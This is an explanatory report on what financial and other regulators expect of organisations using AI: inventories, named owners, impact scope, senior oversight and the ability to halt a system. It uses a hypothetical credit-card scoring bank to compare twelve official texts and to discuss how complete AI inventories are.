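# What regulators expect of firms that use AI: an inventory, a named owner, a known scope of impact, senior oversight and the ability to halt one system

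## What are supervisory expectations, and what are the five controls?

Banks, insurers, securities firms, armed forces and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions. A supervisory expectation is something a regulator tells such organisations it will look for when it examines them, and is often not legally binding. Regulators in quite different fields now expect much the same five controls from organisations that use AI: an inventory of the AI in use, a named owner for each system, a known scope of impact, oversight by senior people, and the ability to halt one system while the others keep running.

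Those five controls are a selection from longer official lists. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists twelve practices. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, also covers data quality, explainability, performance testing, cyber security and supplier management. It lists the ability to halt a system as one of several forms of human oversight.

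### How a supervisor works

Regulators write rules, and supervisors check how individual firms behave. In finance, one body often does both. Examiners ask a bank for its policies, records and committee papers, question its staff, and tell management what they think is wrong. The firm has to support its answers with evidence. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. In its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, OSFI expects institutions to be able to produce evidence of the structure and resources behind their governance of models.

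A supervisor can also act when a firm has broken no specific rule. In the United States, two agencies recently explained this power in detail in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026). Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act makes an "unsafe or unsound practice" a ground for action separate from a violation of law. A federal banking agency can order a bank to stop such a practice, or fine it by the day if it acted recklessly or knowingly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also end the bank's deposit insurance. Congress did not define the phrase. Some courts borrowed a description from John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, who in 1966 called it conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could lead to abnormal risk or loss. On that reading, a bank that let an unchecked model decide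 its lending could face an order even though no statute mentioned models.

In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, narrowed this power by giving "unsafe or unsound practice" its first regulatory definition. Horne had spoken of possible consequences, but under the new definition the practice must have already done material harm to the bank's finances, or be likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also explains a new limit on the "matter requiring attention", the formal finding examiners use to press a bank to fix a problem. They may issue one only for a breach of banking law, or for imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. For lesser weaknesses they can offer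 a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it.

Opponents of the OCC and FDIC's new definition of "unsafe or unsound practices" argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience did not support it. This matters for AI because an inventory or a list of owners is process and paperwork. A US examiner who finds a patchy inventory, but no breach of law and no prospect of material loss, can now do little more than pass on an observation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

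### Law, rule, guidance and sound practice

Section 8 is a law that a legislature passed, and agencies can act only within it. The 2026 definition of an unsafe practice is a binding rule. Two agencies wrote it after inviting public comment, using powers that Congress had given them.

Guidance is weaker. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, describes how a well-run bank manages its quantitative models. The agencies say it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for non-compliance. According to a footnote, however, they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

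A "sound practice", as the FSB uses the term, is even weaker. The FSB calls its twelve practices a menu, says it does not intend to set an international standard, and cannot bind anyone. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, with stronger advice on AI agents.

Firms would be unwise to treat non-binding expectations as optional, though. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), tells clients that the practices are likely to influence supervisors and suggests that financial institutions measure their own governance against them. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says that informal communications from US examiners often work as mandates in practice. A bank that expects the same examiners back next year has a reason to go along with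 them.

### A credit-scoring system and its parts

A hypothetical bank uses a neural network, bought from an outside company, to assess credit card applicants. It feeds the network data on each applicant's cash flow and payment behaviour, and uses the result to approve or decline new cards and requests for higher credit limits. The FSB describes real banks doing each of these things.

The model is the neural network, which estimates an applicant's chance of default from their data. The system is the model and everything around it, such as the data feeds, the cut-off score and the screen where a loan officer can overrule the result. A use case is one purpose for which the bank uses the model or system. Deciding on new cards and deciding on higher limits are separate use cases, even though the bank uses the same model for both. The provider is the company that supplied the model, and the deployer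 is the bank. OSFI, for example, holds institutions accountable for their use of models, including those they bought from others.

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. The bank would be using one if its software identified which documents an applicant had left out, searched the bank's databases for them and wrote to the applicant about any it couldn't find. A description of an agent can become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the FSB's final text that what agents do and can do may change over time, especially if they gain new tools.

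Regulators do not use these terms uniformly. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. OSFI's definition is broader and includes judgemental assumptions and AI methods. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, urged Singapore's financial regulator not to use "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably in its AI guidelines. The card bank, for example, has one model and two use cases, so the length of its inventory depends on which of these the regulator wants counted.

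### The five controls

An AI inventory is a record that an organisation maintains of the AI it uses, with key facts about each system. Examiners use it to learn what is running. At the card bank, someone first has to ask each department what it uses, because the lending department may have bought the scoring model without telling the risk department, and staff elsewhere may be using tools that nobody approved (the FSB calls this "shadow AI"). Someone then records the model's name and version, supplier, approved uses, data sources and last review date. The FSB found that large international banks kept such records in dedicated software, while some banks with less AI used spreadsheets.

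The named owner is the identified person who answers for the scoring system, at this bank perhaps the head of card lending. The owner makes sure that the system is properly monitored and its documentation is up to date, and is the person to contact when approvals suddenly double. OSFI is less strict and accepts a unit in place of an individual. It also distinguishes the owner from the reviewer who tests the model, the approver who permits its use and the user who relies on its output, although the owner may also be the user.

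The scope of impact is the people, decisions, products and other systems that a failure would affect. To find it for the scoring system, the bank traces where the score is used. A faulty score can lead the bank to refuse applicants who would have repaid or lend to applicants who cannot repay. It also affects customers who asked for higher limits, and may affect work that the lending department never thinks about, such as another team's forecast of loan losses based on the same scores. The FSB's list of things to document therefore includes the business lines, regions, products and customers affected, and the dependencies between use cases.

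Senior oversight is the duty of the board and top executives to set limits on AI use, fund the controls and act on reports. The FSB suggests, for example, that a board might ban fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The card bank's directors might let the system approve small credit lines by itself but require a person to review every refusal. They would then have to pay for the reviewers. They would also need regular reports on what failed and what management did about it, or they could not tell whether the limit still made sense.

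The last control is the ability to stop or suspend the scoring system while it is running, without stopping the bank's other systems. The FSB uses the phrase "kill switch" for a range of mechanisms, from complete shutdown to a gradual return of the work to people. Applications keep arriving after the software stops, so the bank needs a fallback, meaning a manual process or simpler system that takes over. OSFI expects contingency plans for a model that fails or becomes unavailable, and expects firms to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. In one of the FSB's illustrations, a retail lender adopts a machine-learning method with hundreds of input features and keeps running its older, non-AI model alongside it to compare the results. That lender would also have a fallback ready. If the card bank's staff can only switch off the model as a whole, a problem with new cards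 will also stop decisions on higher limits.

### Who does the work, and how much of it

Financial firms commonly divide such work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which at the card bank is the lending department. It runs the scoring system and makes the first assessment of its results and risks. The second line is the risk function, which monitors AI across the whole bank and makes its own assessment. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance that the other two are doing their jobs.

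Guidance differs on how much separation this requires. The FSB calls it essential that testing, risk management and audit stay functionally separate from the development team. The US agencies want the people who challenge a model to be independent enough to be objective, but they say the quality of validation (the check that a model performs as expected) depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. A lender with a single small data team would find the US expectation much easier to meet.

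Regulators expect stricter control where risk is higher, a principle called proportionality. Under OSFI's guideline, each model's risk rating determines how often it is reviewed, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. A firm may exempt models with negligible risk from most of these requirements. Expectations also depend on the firm's size. The US agencies expect their guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

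Regulators usually call how much a system matters its materiality. The US agencies judge this by the model's purpose and its exposure, which is how much weight its output carries in business decisions. By that measure, the card-scoring model deserves close attention and a tool that sorts incoming post deserves little. The FSB warns that a system's risk may not match its materiality. An AI agent with a trivial task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data, and could do serious harm if it went outside its instructions. A firm that ranked its systems only by the importance of their tasks would put that agent in the lowest tier.

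Much of this framework predates the current interest in AI. The oldest route by which the five controls reached AI is model risk management, the banking practice of listing, testing and governing quantitative models, which began with statistical models. US regulators formalised it in 2011 and replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI (which produces text, images and the like) and agentic AI, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing to include. A bank must work out suitable controls for those from its own risk management practices. The US guidance therefore covers the card bank's neural network, but it would not cover an agent that chased up applicants' missing documents.

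## Which regulators ask for the five controls, and how closely do they agree?

Twelve official texts show how far regulators agree on the five controls. Seven were written for financial firms and five for other organisations. Some are laws that carry fines, and others are advice that firms don't have to follow.

### Seven texts for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines set out supervisory expectations, not law, and apply to all financial institutions in Singapore and to every form of AI, including generative AI and agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives two starting dates: 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over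 the life cycle of each system. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that in 2027 firms must have an inventory and be able to assess risks, and that in 2028 they must also be able to test and monitor their systems and keep them under human control.

MAS relaxed one proposal after industry objected. Its November 2025 draft proposed that firms with material exposure to AI risk set up a dedicated committee drawn from several departments. ASIFMA objected that most firms already had risk or cyber security committees that could do the work. The final version lets firms use existing bodies if these provide adequate oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. MAS also said that basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough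 for low-stakes uses like proofreading emails.

In April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) wrote to the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises, after examining AI use at a group of large firms in late 2025. The letter creates no new rules, because APRA considers that its existing standards already cover AI. But APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement against firms that fail to identify, manage or control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

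Canada and the United Kingdom treat AI as part of model risk management. OSFI issued Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Both documents set expectations rather than binding rules.

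The FSB's sound practices are voluntary. The final version of 15 October 2026 keeps the June draft's division into four practices on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from inception to retirement. The changes mostly concern agents. CNA reports that the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped a line advising firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

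In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued revised model risk guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026, which they describe as unenforceable. State regulators oversee insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance department issues it. Roughly half of the states had issued it by 2025. Their insurance departments use it to tell insurers how existing insurance law applies to AI and what documents examiners may ask for.

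### Five texts from other fields

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the twelve and has the heaviest penalties. It became law in August 2024, but amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

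Two American texts bind parts of the government itself. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI, with exceptions for national security systems. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use machine learning.

In health care and driving, the relevant rules bind manufacturers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers diagnostic software as well as physical devices. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance without the driver's input. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must meet its requirements before the authorities will approve the system.

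### The comparison

In the table, "required" means a binding duty, and "expected" means something a supervisor looks for that is not legally binding. "Suggested" marks the FSB's voluntary practices. "Common practice" and "sound practice" are the US banking agencies' own descriptions. "Partly" means a duty covers only some of the control.

| Text | Date and legal force | Inventory | Named owner | Scope of impact | Senior oversight | Halt |
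|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS guidelines, Singapore | October 2026; not binding; apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | Expected | Expected; the inventory records the people accountable | Expected | Expected | Partly: firms should consider suspending risky third-party AI |
| APRA letter, Australia | April 2026; guidance on existing binding standards | Expected | Expected; person or unit not specified | Expected | Expected | Absent, though critical operations need a fallback |
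| OSFI Guideline E-23, Canada | September 2025; not binding; applies from May 2027 | Expected, except for negligible-risk models | Expected; may be a unit | Expected | Expected | Partly: limits on use, contingency plans, retirement |
| PRA SS1/23, United Kingdom | May 2023; not binding; in effect since May 2024 | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Partly: limits on use |
| FSB sound practices | October 2026; voluntary | Suggested | Suggested, as clear accountabilities | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested, as one form of human oversight |
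| SR 26-2, US banking | April 2026; not enforceable | Common practice | Sound practice; may be several people | Sound practice | Absent | Absent |
| NAIC bulletin, US insurance | December 2023; guidance, issued state by state | Expected | Partly: roles and lines of authority | Expected | Expected | Absent |
| EU AI Act | 2024, amended 2026; law; main duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Partly: registration of high-risk systems | Required, as people assigned to oversee the system | Required of providers and some deployers | Partly: providers must define management's responsibilities | Required |
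| M-25-21, US agencies | April 2025; binds agencies | Required | Partly: a chief AI officer for each agency | Required for high-impact uses | Required | Required for high-impact uses that fail minimum standards |
| Directive 3000.09, US defence | January 2023; binds the department | Absent | Partly: those who authorise or operate the weapon | Required | Required | Required |
| Medical Device Regulation, EU | Applied since May 2021; law | Partly: manufacturers register devices | Required, as a person responsible for compliance | Required | Required | Partly: withdrawal or recall |
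| UN Regulation No. 157, driving | In force since January 2021; binding where countries apply it | Absent | Absent | Required, as limits on where the system may operate | Absent | Required; the driver can switch it off |

### Impact on whom?

Scope of impact is the only control that appears in every row. Regulators in all these fields want organisations to work out what harm a failure could cause, and most want stricter treatment where the harm could be greater, but they differ on whose losses organisations should count.

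The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. OSFI also starts from financial harm to the institution, although its rating factors include effects on customers. MAS directly considers harm to customers and other stakeholders. It says credit decisions and insurance underwriting need more attention because they can unfairly deny people a financial product. The American insurance commissioners also tie the strictness of controls to the risk to consumers. Under the EU AI Act, some deployers, including those that score people's creditworthiness, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

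These differences could change how the card bank in the earlier example ranks its scoring model. Suppose the model wrongly rejects a few thousand people who would have repaid. The bank loses some interest income, which may be trivial compared with its total lending. It could give the model a low rating if it considers only its own losses, but place it in the top tier if it counts the rejected applicants.

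Regulators and firms also disagree about whether a system's complexity should affect the rating. The MAS draft based the rating on impact, complexity and reliance, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). ASIFMA argued that complexity is an unreliable guide to risk, which it said depends on how a firm uses the AI, how much the firm relies on it and what could go wrong. The US agencies count complexity towards a model's inherent risk, not its materiality.

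### What senior people have to do

All the documents except SR 26-2 and the driving regulation call for senior oversight, but they differ widely in the form it takes. APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management. OSFI gives most of the work to senior management, which must define roles, find people with the right skills and make sure the board receives reports on model risk. US federal agencies above a certain size must have an AI governance board led by a senior official.

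The defence directive involves senior people much more directly. Named senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them, whereas a bank director may never hear of a particular model unless it causes trouble. The table lists both arrangements under senior oversight, although they have little in common beyond the seniority of the people involved.

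### One word, several kinds of inventory

All seven financial texts discuss an inventory, though the US banking agencies only describe it as common practice. The contents of the inventory vary. APRA expects it to cover AI tools and use cases. OSFI expects it to cover models, with or without AI, except those whose risk is negligible, and to keep recently retired models for a reasonable period. The US agencies describe a record of models in use or under development. MAS expects firms to record their uses of AI, along with details of the underlying systems and models.

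A bank that operates in all four countries could therefore give each regulator an accurate list, each of a different length. A chatbot that helps staff find internal documents would probably go on APRA's list as a tool. It might be left off OSFI's list because its risk is negligible, and the US guidance would not apply to it because generative AI is out of scope.

Outside finance, the word "inventory" describes the requirements less well. M-25-21 requires agencies to compile an inventory of their AI use cases every year and, with some exceptions, publish it. The EU AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public bodies that deploy such systems to register their use, but it does not generally require private companies to list the AI they use. Medical device makers also register their products. Authorities can use these registers to see what is on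 the market, but a hospital that wants to know which AI its departments use would still have to make its own list.

### Who counts as an owner?

OSFI's definition of a model owner covers "unit(s) or individual(s)", so a Canadian bank could name its retail credit analytics team as the owner. A team is still there after its head resigns, but when something goes wrong, each member can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

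APRA expects "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle" but does not specify whether the owner must be a person. The US agencies refer to the individual or individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, so a single model may have several owners. MAS comes closest to the strict idea of a named owner, since it says the inventory should include the humans accountable for a system, according to The Straits Times. The PRA adds a layer above the individual model by expecting a bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. Regulators can hold such managers personally to account.

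Regulators in other fields require firms to name people for other reasons. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They monitor the system and can intervene, but need not be the people who decided to use it or who pay for its upkeep. A medical device maker must have someone responsible for regulatory compliance, who may cover every device the company sells. Both count as named owners in the table, but this is a lenient reading. A strict test, requiring one identified person to answer for one system, would lower most of the cells in that column to "partly".

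### Does the ability to halt vary most?

By a simple count, the texts differ more on this control than on any other. Five of the twelve include a fairly full version, four include part of it and three leave it out. The owner control would come close on the strict test.

Most of the variation is between finance and the other fields. Only one of the seven financial texts, the FSB's practices, includes an explicit means of stopping a running system, compared with four of the five texts outside finance. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Weapon operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and a driver must be able to turn off automated lane keeping. Inventories are standard in finance, but M-25-21 is the only text outside it with a full version of this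 control.

This probably reflects what each authority regulates. Product rules cover one weapon, device or car system at a time, so it makes sense for them to require a stop control but not an inventory of everything the user owns. A bank supervisor oversees a firm that may run hundreds of models, and first needs to find out what they are. Many of those models produce estimates that staff use days or weeks later, so nobody needs to stop them within seconds.

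The financial texts may also imply that firms need some ability to stop an AI system, even where they don't state it. APRA expects boards to oversee clearly defined triggers for timely action when AI is not operating as expected, and credible fallbacks where it supports critical operations. It would be hard to act in time or switch to a fallback without a way to stop the system. MAS tells firms to consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third party's AI service if they cannot reduce its risks to an acceptable level. OSFI wants institutions to modify, replace or retire models that are no longer fit for purpose. These expectations are still weaker than a requirement to be able to halt a system on demand. For example, a bank could take three months to replace a supplier and still satisfy MAS.

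### The American counterexample

SR 26-2 fits the pattern least well of the financial texts. The 2011 guidance it replaced said banks should maintain comprehensive information on their models, and it made the board and senior management responsible for governing model risk. In the 2026 version, the Federal Reserve and its partners call an inventory "common industry practice" and describe what an effective one contains, but they do not tell banks to keep one. They say nothing about the board's duties. They also do not ask banks to be able to halt a model, though they suggest that a bank might limit the use of one it has not yet validated. For a model whose performance has declined, they mention adjustment or redevelopment.

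The agencies' promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance is also far milder than APRA's warning to firms that neglect similar work.

The agencies justify the lighter approach by arguing that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A small lender with two simple models, for example, has little use for a global bank's system of controls. The agencies also cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

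The only reason the agencies give for leaving out generative and agentic AI is that they are new. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on how banks use them. Waiting has some merit because much of the guidance concerns validation, which includes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. That works well for a predicted default rate but not for a letter drafted by a chatbot, which has no later outcome to compare it with. APRA found a similar mismatch in Australia, where firms were relying on occasional sample checks to test AI that changes over time.

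Other regulators responded to the novelty of AI agents by saying more about them. The FSB strengthened its advice on agents, partly because firms are increasingly interested in adopting them and because they bring distinct risks, CNA reports. MAS covered agents from the start and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would help. Even ASIFMA, which wanted lighter rules in Singapore, did not ask MAS to leave agents out. It recommended broad principles, warning that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete.

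The American guidance is a set of broad, unenforceable principles, so covering the newest systems would have carried little risk of locking banks into outdated rules. By excluding those systems, the agencies left banks with the least direction on the technology they know least about.

SR 26-2 is nevertheless weaker evidence against the five controls than it first appears. The agencies do not dispute that inventories, clear responsibilities and attention to materiality are useful, but they decline to make them expectations. The US government is also stricter with itself than with banks, since M-25-21 requires federal agencies to keep inventories, set up senior oversight and stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards. Large American banks with foreign operations will face stricter regulators abroad anyway. ASIFMA says many parent companies already keep a single global inventory,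 and they would have little reason to remove the American entries.

### The official lists are longer

None of the twelve texts presents the five controls as a set. The FSB comes closest, because its twelve practices include all five. It lists senior oversight, clear accountabilities, and risk management with proper documentation under governance of the whole firm, and lists human oversight and the assessment of materiality and risk under the management of individual use cases. Skadden says the FSB's list consolidates expectations that are emerging across major financial regulators, and the table mostly supports this, except for the United States.

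The FSB's other seven practices fall outside the five controls. They cover areas such as data quality, testing, staff skills and the choice of model. MAS also goes beyond the five controls to include data governance, fairness, testing and change management, and the EU AI Act has further requirements on data, accuracy and record-keeping.

These omissions matter. The card bank could list its scoring model, name an owner, trace every decision the model affects, report on it to the board and have a tested way to switch it off. But if it had trained the model on faulty data and never checked the results, nobody would know that the model should be switched off.

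## What does an AI inventory record, and how complete are inventories?

A firm builds an AI inventory by finding the AI systems it uses, deciding which to list and recording key facts about each one listed. It then has to update the entries as systems change and mark which systems it has retired. Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to correct, because a system left off the inventory has no entry to review.

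### Building the list

A firm can find the AI it uses by asking its staff or searching its computers. Asking usually means attestation, in which each department head signs a statement of what the department uses. Searching, or automated discovery, means running software that scans networks and installed programs for known AI tools. ASIFMA asked MAS whether it expected automated discovery, manual attestation or a combination of the two.

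Combining the two methods makes sense because they miss different things. The card bank's head of lending may not know that the department's document scanner contains AI. A network scan can show that an employee connected to a well-known chatbot, but not whether they wanted to correct a spelling or assess a loan application.

The firm then decides what to include in the inventory. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, takes a wide view. Its recent examples of good practice cover AI that a firm built or bought, AI embedded in another system, and AI that staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

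When firms asked OSFI for a narrower definition of a model, it kept the broad one but said that only models that carry risk to the institution need to go on the inventory, so firms don't have to list every model they identify. OSFI also warned firms about models that run outside their production environment (the controlled systems they use for live work). Even an analyst's one-off model that seems too minor to list can be risky, because the usual controls don't apply to it.

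The FSB advises firms to start keeping records while they are still working out whether an idea is feasible. Firms can add AI to an existing list of models, suppliers or computer systems. They then need a rule for when later changes require an update to the entry. For models that keep learning from new data, OSFI expects a firm to set its own criteria for what counts as a material change.

A firm should keep a retired system's entry on file, marked as retired. If an applicant complains about a refusal from last year, the card bank needs to know which version of the model produced the score, even if it has since replaced that model.

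### What each field is for

The table applies the fields in the FSB's June draft to the card bank's scoring system.

| Field | The card bank's entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and underlying model | Scores card applicants; neural network from an outside supplier, with the reason for choosing it | Tells staff what is running and where it came from |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | New cards and higher limits, but not mortgages | Exposes uses that nobody tested |
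| Materiality, risk and safeguards | High; a person reviews refusals | Determines how strict the controls should be |
| Parties affected | Card applicants and existing customers, by region | Shows whom to contact after a failure |
| Assumptions and limitations | Works poorly for people with little payment history | Warns users when to distrust the score |
| Data sources | Cash flow and payment records | Helps trace a faulty data feed to the systems that used it |
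| Accountability | Head of card lending | Identifies who must act |
| Dependencies | The supplier; the loan-loss forecast that uses the scores | Shows what else a failure could disrupt |
| Life-cycle status | In operation | Separates live systems from trials and retired ones |
| Test findings | Date of the last check; one repair outstanding | Shows whether anyone has checked the system recently |
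| Supplier information | Terms of use, certifications, the bank's own modifications | Records what the bank knows about a product it didn't build |

Some of these fields are useful only in combination. If a bank finds the model scoring mortgage applicants, it can tell from the permitted uses that something is wrong, but it needs the accountability field to know whom to call. The FSB found that some large banks' inventory software also tracks approvals and unresolved problems automatically, and identifies models that depend on one another. A spreadsheet can hold the same information, but someone has to identify those dependencies by hand.

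Generative AI needs extra records. Its behaviour depends partly on prompts, the written instructions a firm gives it, so a small change in wording can alter the results even if the model stays the same. The FSB suggests keeping each version of a prompt so staff can return to an earlier one. It also suggests logging the model's settings and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. If a supplier controls these, the firm's contract should require the supplier to provide information promptly.

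The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire, defines an AI system record more loosely. The record can include technical documents, risk assessments and data records, and may be just a collection of files. The questionnaire's standard is a "complete and up-to-date record" of all the AI an organisation develops or uses, but its first question is only whether the organisation keeps a record, which is much easier to answer than whether anything is missing from it.

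### One model, four use cases or six agents

Suppose the card bank also buys a language model, which generates text, and uses it in four processes. The model summarises complaints, drafts replies to customers, answers staff questions about bank policy and checks applicants' documents. Three agents check the applicants' documents. One reads them, one searches the bank's databases for missing ones and one writes to the applicant. The other three processes use one agent each.

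| What the bank counts | Entries | What the count can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | That one of the uses affects whether people get credit |
| Use cases | 4 | That all four would fail together if the supplier's model failed |
| Agents | 6 | Which agents work together, and for what purpose |

If the bank lists only the model, it must give the policy search and the document checks the same risk rating, and one of them will get the wrong controls. If it lists four use cases with four owners, each owner may assume that someone else is responsible for the model's supplier. If it lists six agents, a director can see which software is running but could easily miss that three of the agents handle the same credit application.

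The bank can avoid most of this by linking the entries. It can do so in the inventory that MAS expects, which records the models behind the uses, and the FSB's dependency field serves a similar purpose. If the supplier announces a fault, the bank can look up the model and find all four uses. But maintaining the links takes work, because every new use or replacement model changes several records.

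Firms in Singapore worried about what counts as one entry. ASIFMA told MAS that the regulator's draft didn't make clear whether several agents running on one AI system needed separate entries, and that separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable. ASIFMA also asked whether AI relevant to Singapore meant AI that supports clients whose accounts are booked there, AI that local staff use, or AI inside a global platform that has little to do with the country. An international bank could therefore list too many or too few entries even if it agreed with MAS on what a use case is.

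### How some banks record agents

Banks that use AI agents have started to add fields for them to their inventories. The FSB found inventories that gave each agent an identifier and listed its components, the tools it could access and its guardrails. An identifier helps investigators work out which agent changed a record. The list of tools shows what an agent could do if it went wrong, which may be far more than its job requires.

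Some banks build an agent once and reuse it for many purposes. They give the agent its own record of permitted uses and known risks, so that each team doesn't have to describe it again. At the more mature banks, a reviewer also certifies the agent for use within set limits, and the inventory records the certification and the limits.

At the card bank, a reviewer might certify the letter-writing agent to read applicants' names and send one of five approved letters. The mortgage team could then use it for the same task without a full new review. But if someone let the agent edit applicants' files, it would exceed its certified limits and need another review. New tools or prompts can also change what an agent does, so a certificate's reliability depends on how well the bank controls who can add them.

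Certifying agents one at a time can also miss risks that arise when they work together. An agent that reads confidential files and an agent that writes to customers may each be safe alone, but together they could send confidential information to the wrong person. The FSB warns that agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, and ASIFMA asked MAS for guidance on how risks grow along a chain of agents. The FSB's account of certification draws on examples from some banks and gives no figures on how many banks certify agents or whether certification prevents failures. The FSB expects inventory fields to develop further as industry norms and regulators' expectations mature.

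### Why inventories miss AI

The hardest AI to find may be inside software the firm already owns. A supplier can add an AI feature to a payroll or document program in a routine update, so there is no purchase to prompt someone to record it in the inventory. ASIFMA said its members were concerned that suppliers often changed their AI products without notice, and it expected most outside services to include some AI eventually.

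A bank might buy a customer service program whose maker gets its language model from another company. Firms asked OSFI whether such a model belonged in their risk framework, and what to do about vendors who refuse to share documentation. OSFI said that a review of a bought model should include the models that feed it, and that the institution is responsible for getting adequate documentation from vendors. However, a small bank may have little leverage over a large software company.

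Staff also use unapproved tools. An employee might paste a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal phone, where the bank's network scan can't detect it. Attestation may also miss this, since people have a reason not to report use that could get them into trouble. The FSB describes firms that restrict staff to specified AI tools on prescribed platforms. This makes approved use easier to record, and it may reduce unapproved use if the official tools are good enough that staff don't want to use others.

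The narrower the definition a firm uses, the more systems its inventory leaves out. A bank that lists only what the US model risk guidance covers would omit its generative AI, because the guidance excludes it. Even with a broad definition, one department may count its fraud filter as AI while another treats a nearly identical filter as ordinary software.

Short-lived agents are hard to inventory for a different reason. Software can create an agent for one task and delete it minutes later, so a quarterly survey would miss it. Writing a full entry for each one would make little sense. A firm could instead list the template the software uses to create agents, including the tools it allows them, and log each agent automatically. The inventory would then show what kinds of agent the software can create, and investigators could check the logs to see which agents had existed.

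### What auditors found in government inventories

Public bodies offer some of the clearest figures on completeness, because auditors have checked their inventories and published the results. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed AI at 23 large federal agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO checked their inventories against the government's instructions and found that only five agencies had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

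In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit checked central government's AI systems against the government's public register of algorithms. The 70 organisations it asked reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 20, were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory, which helps to explain the low figure.

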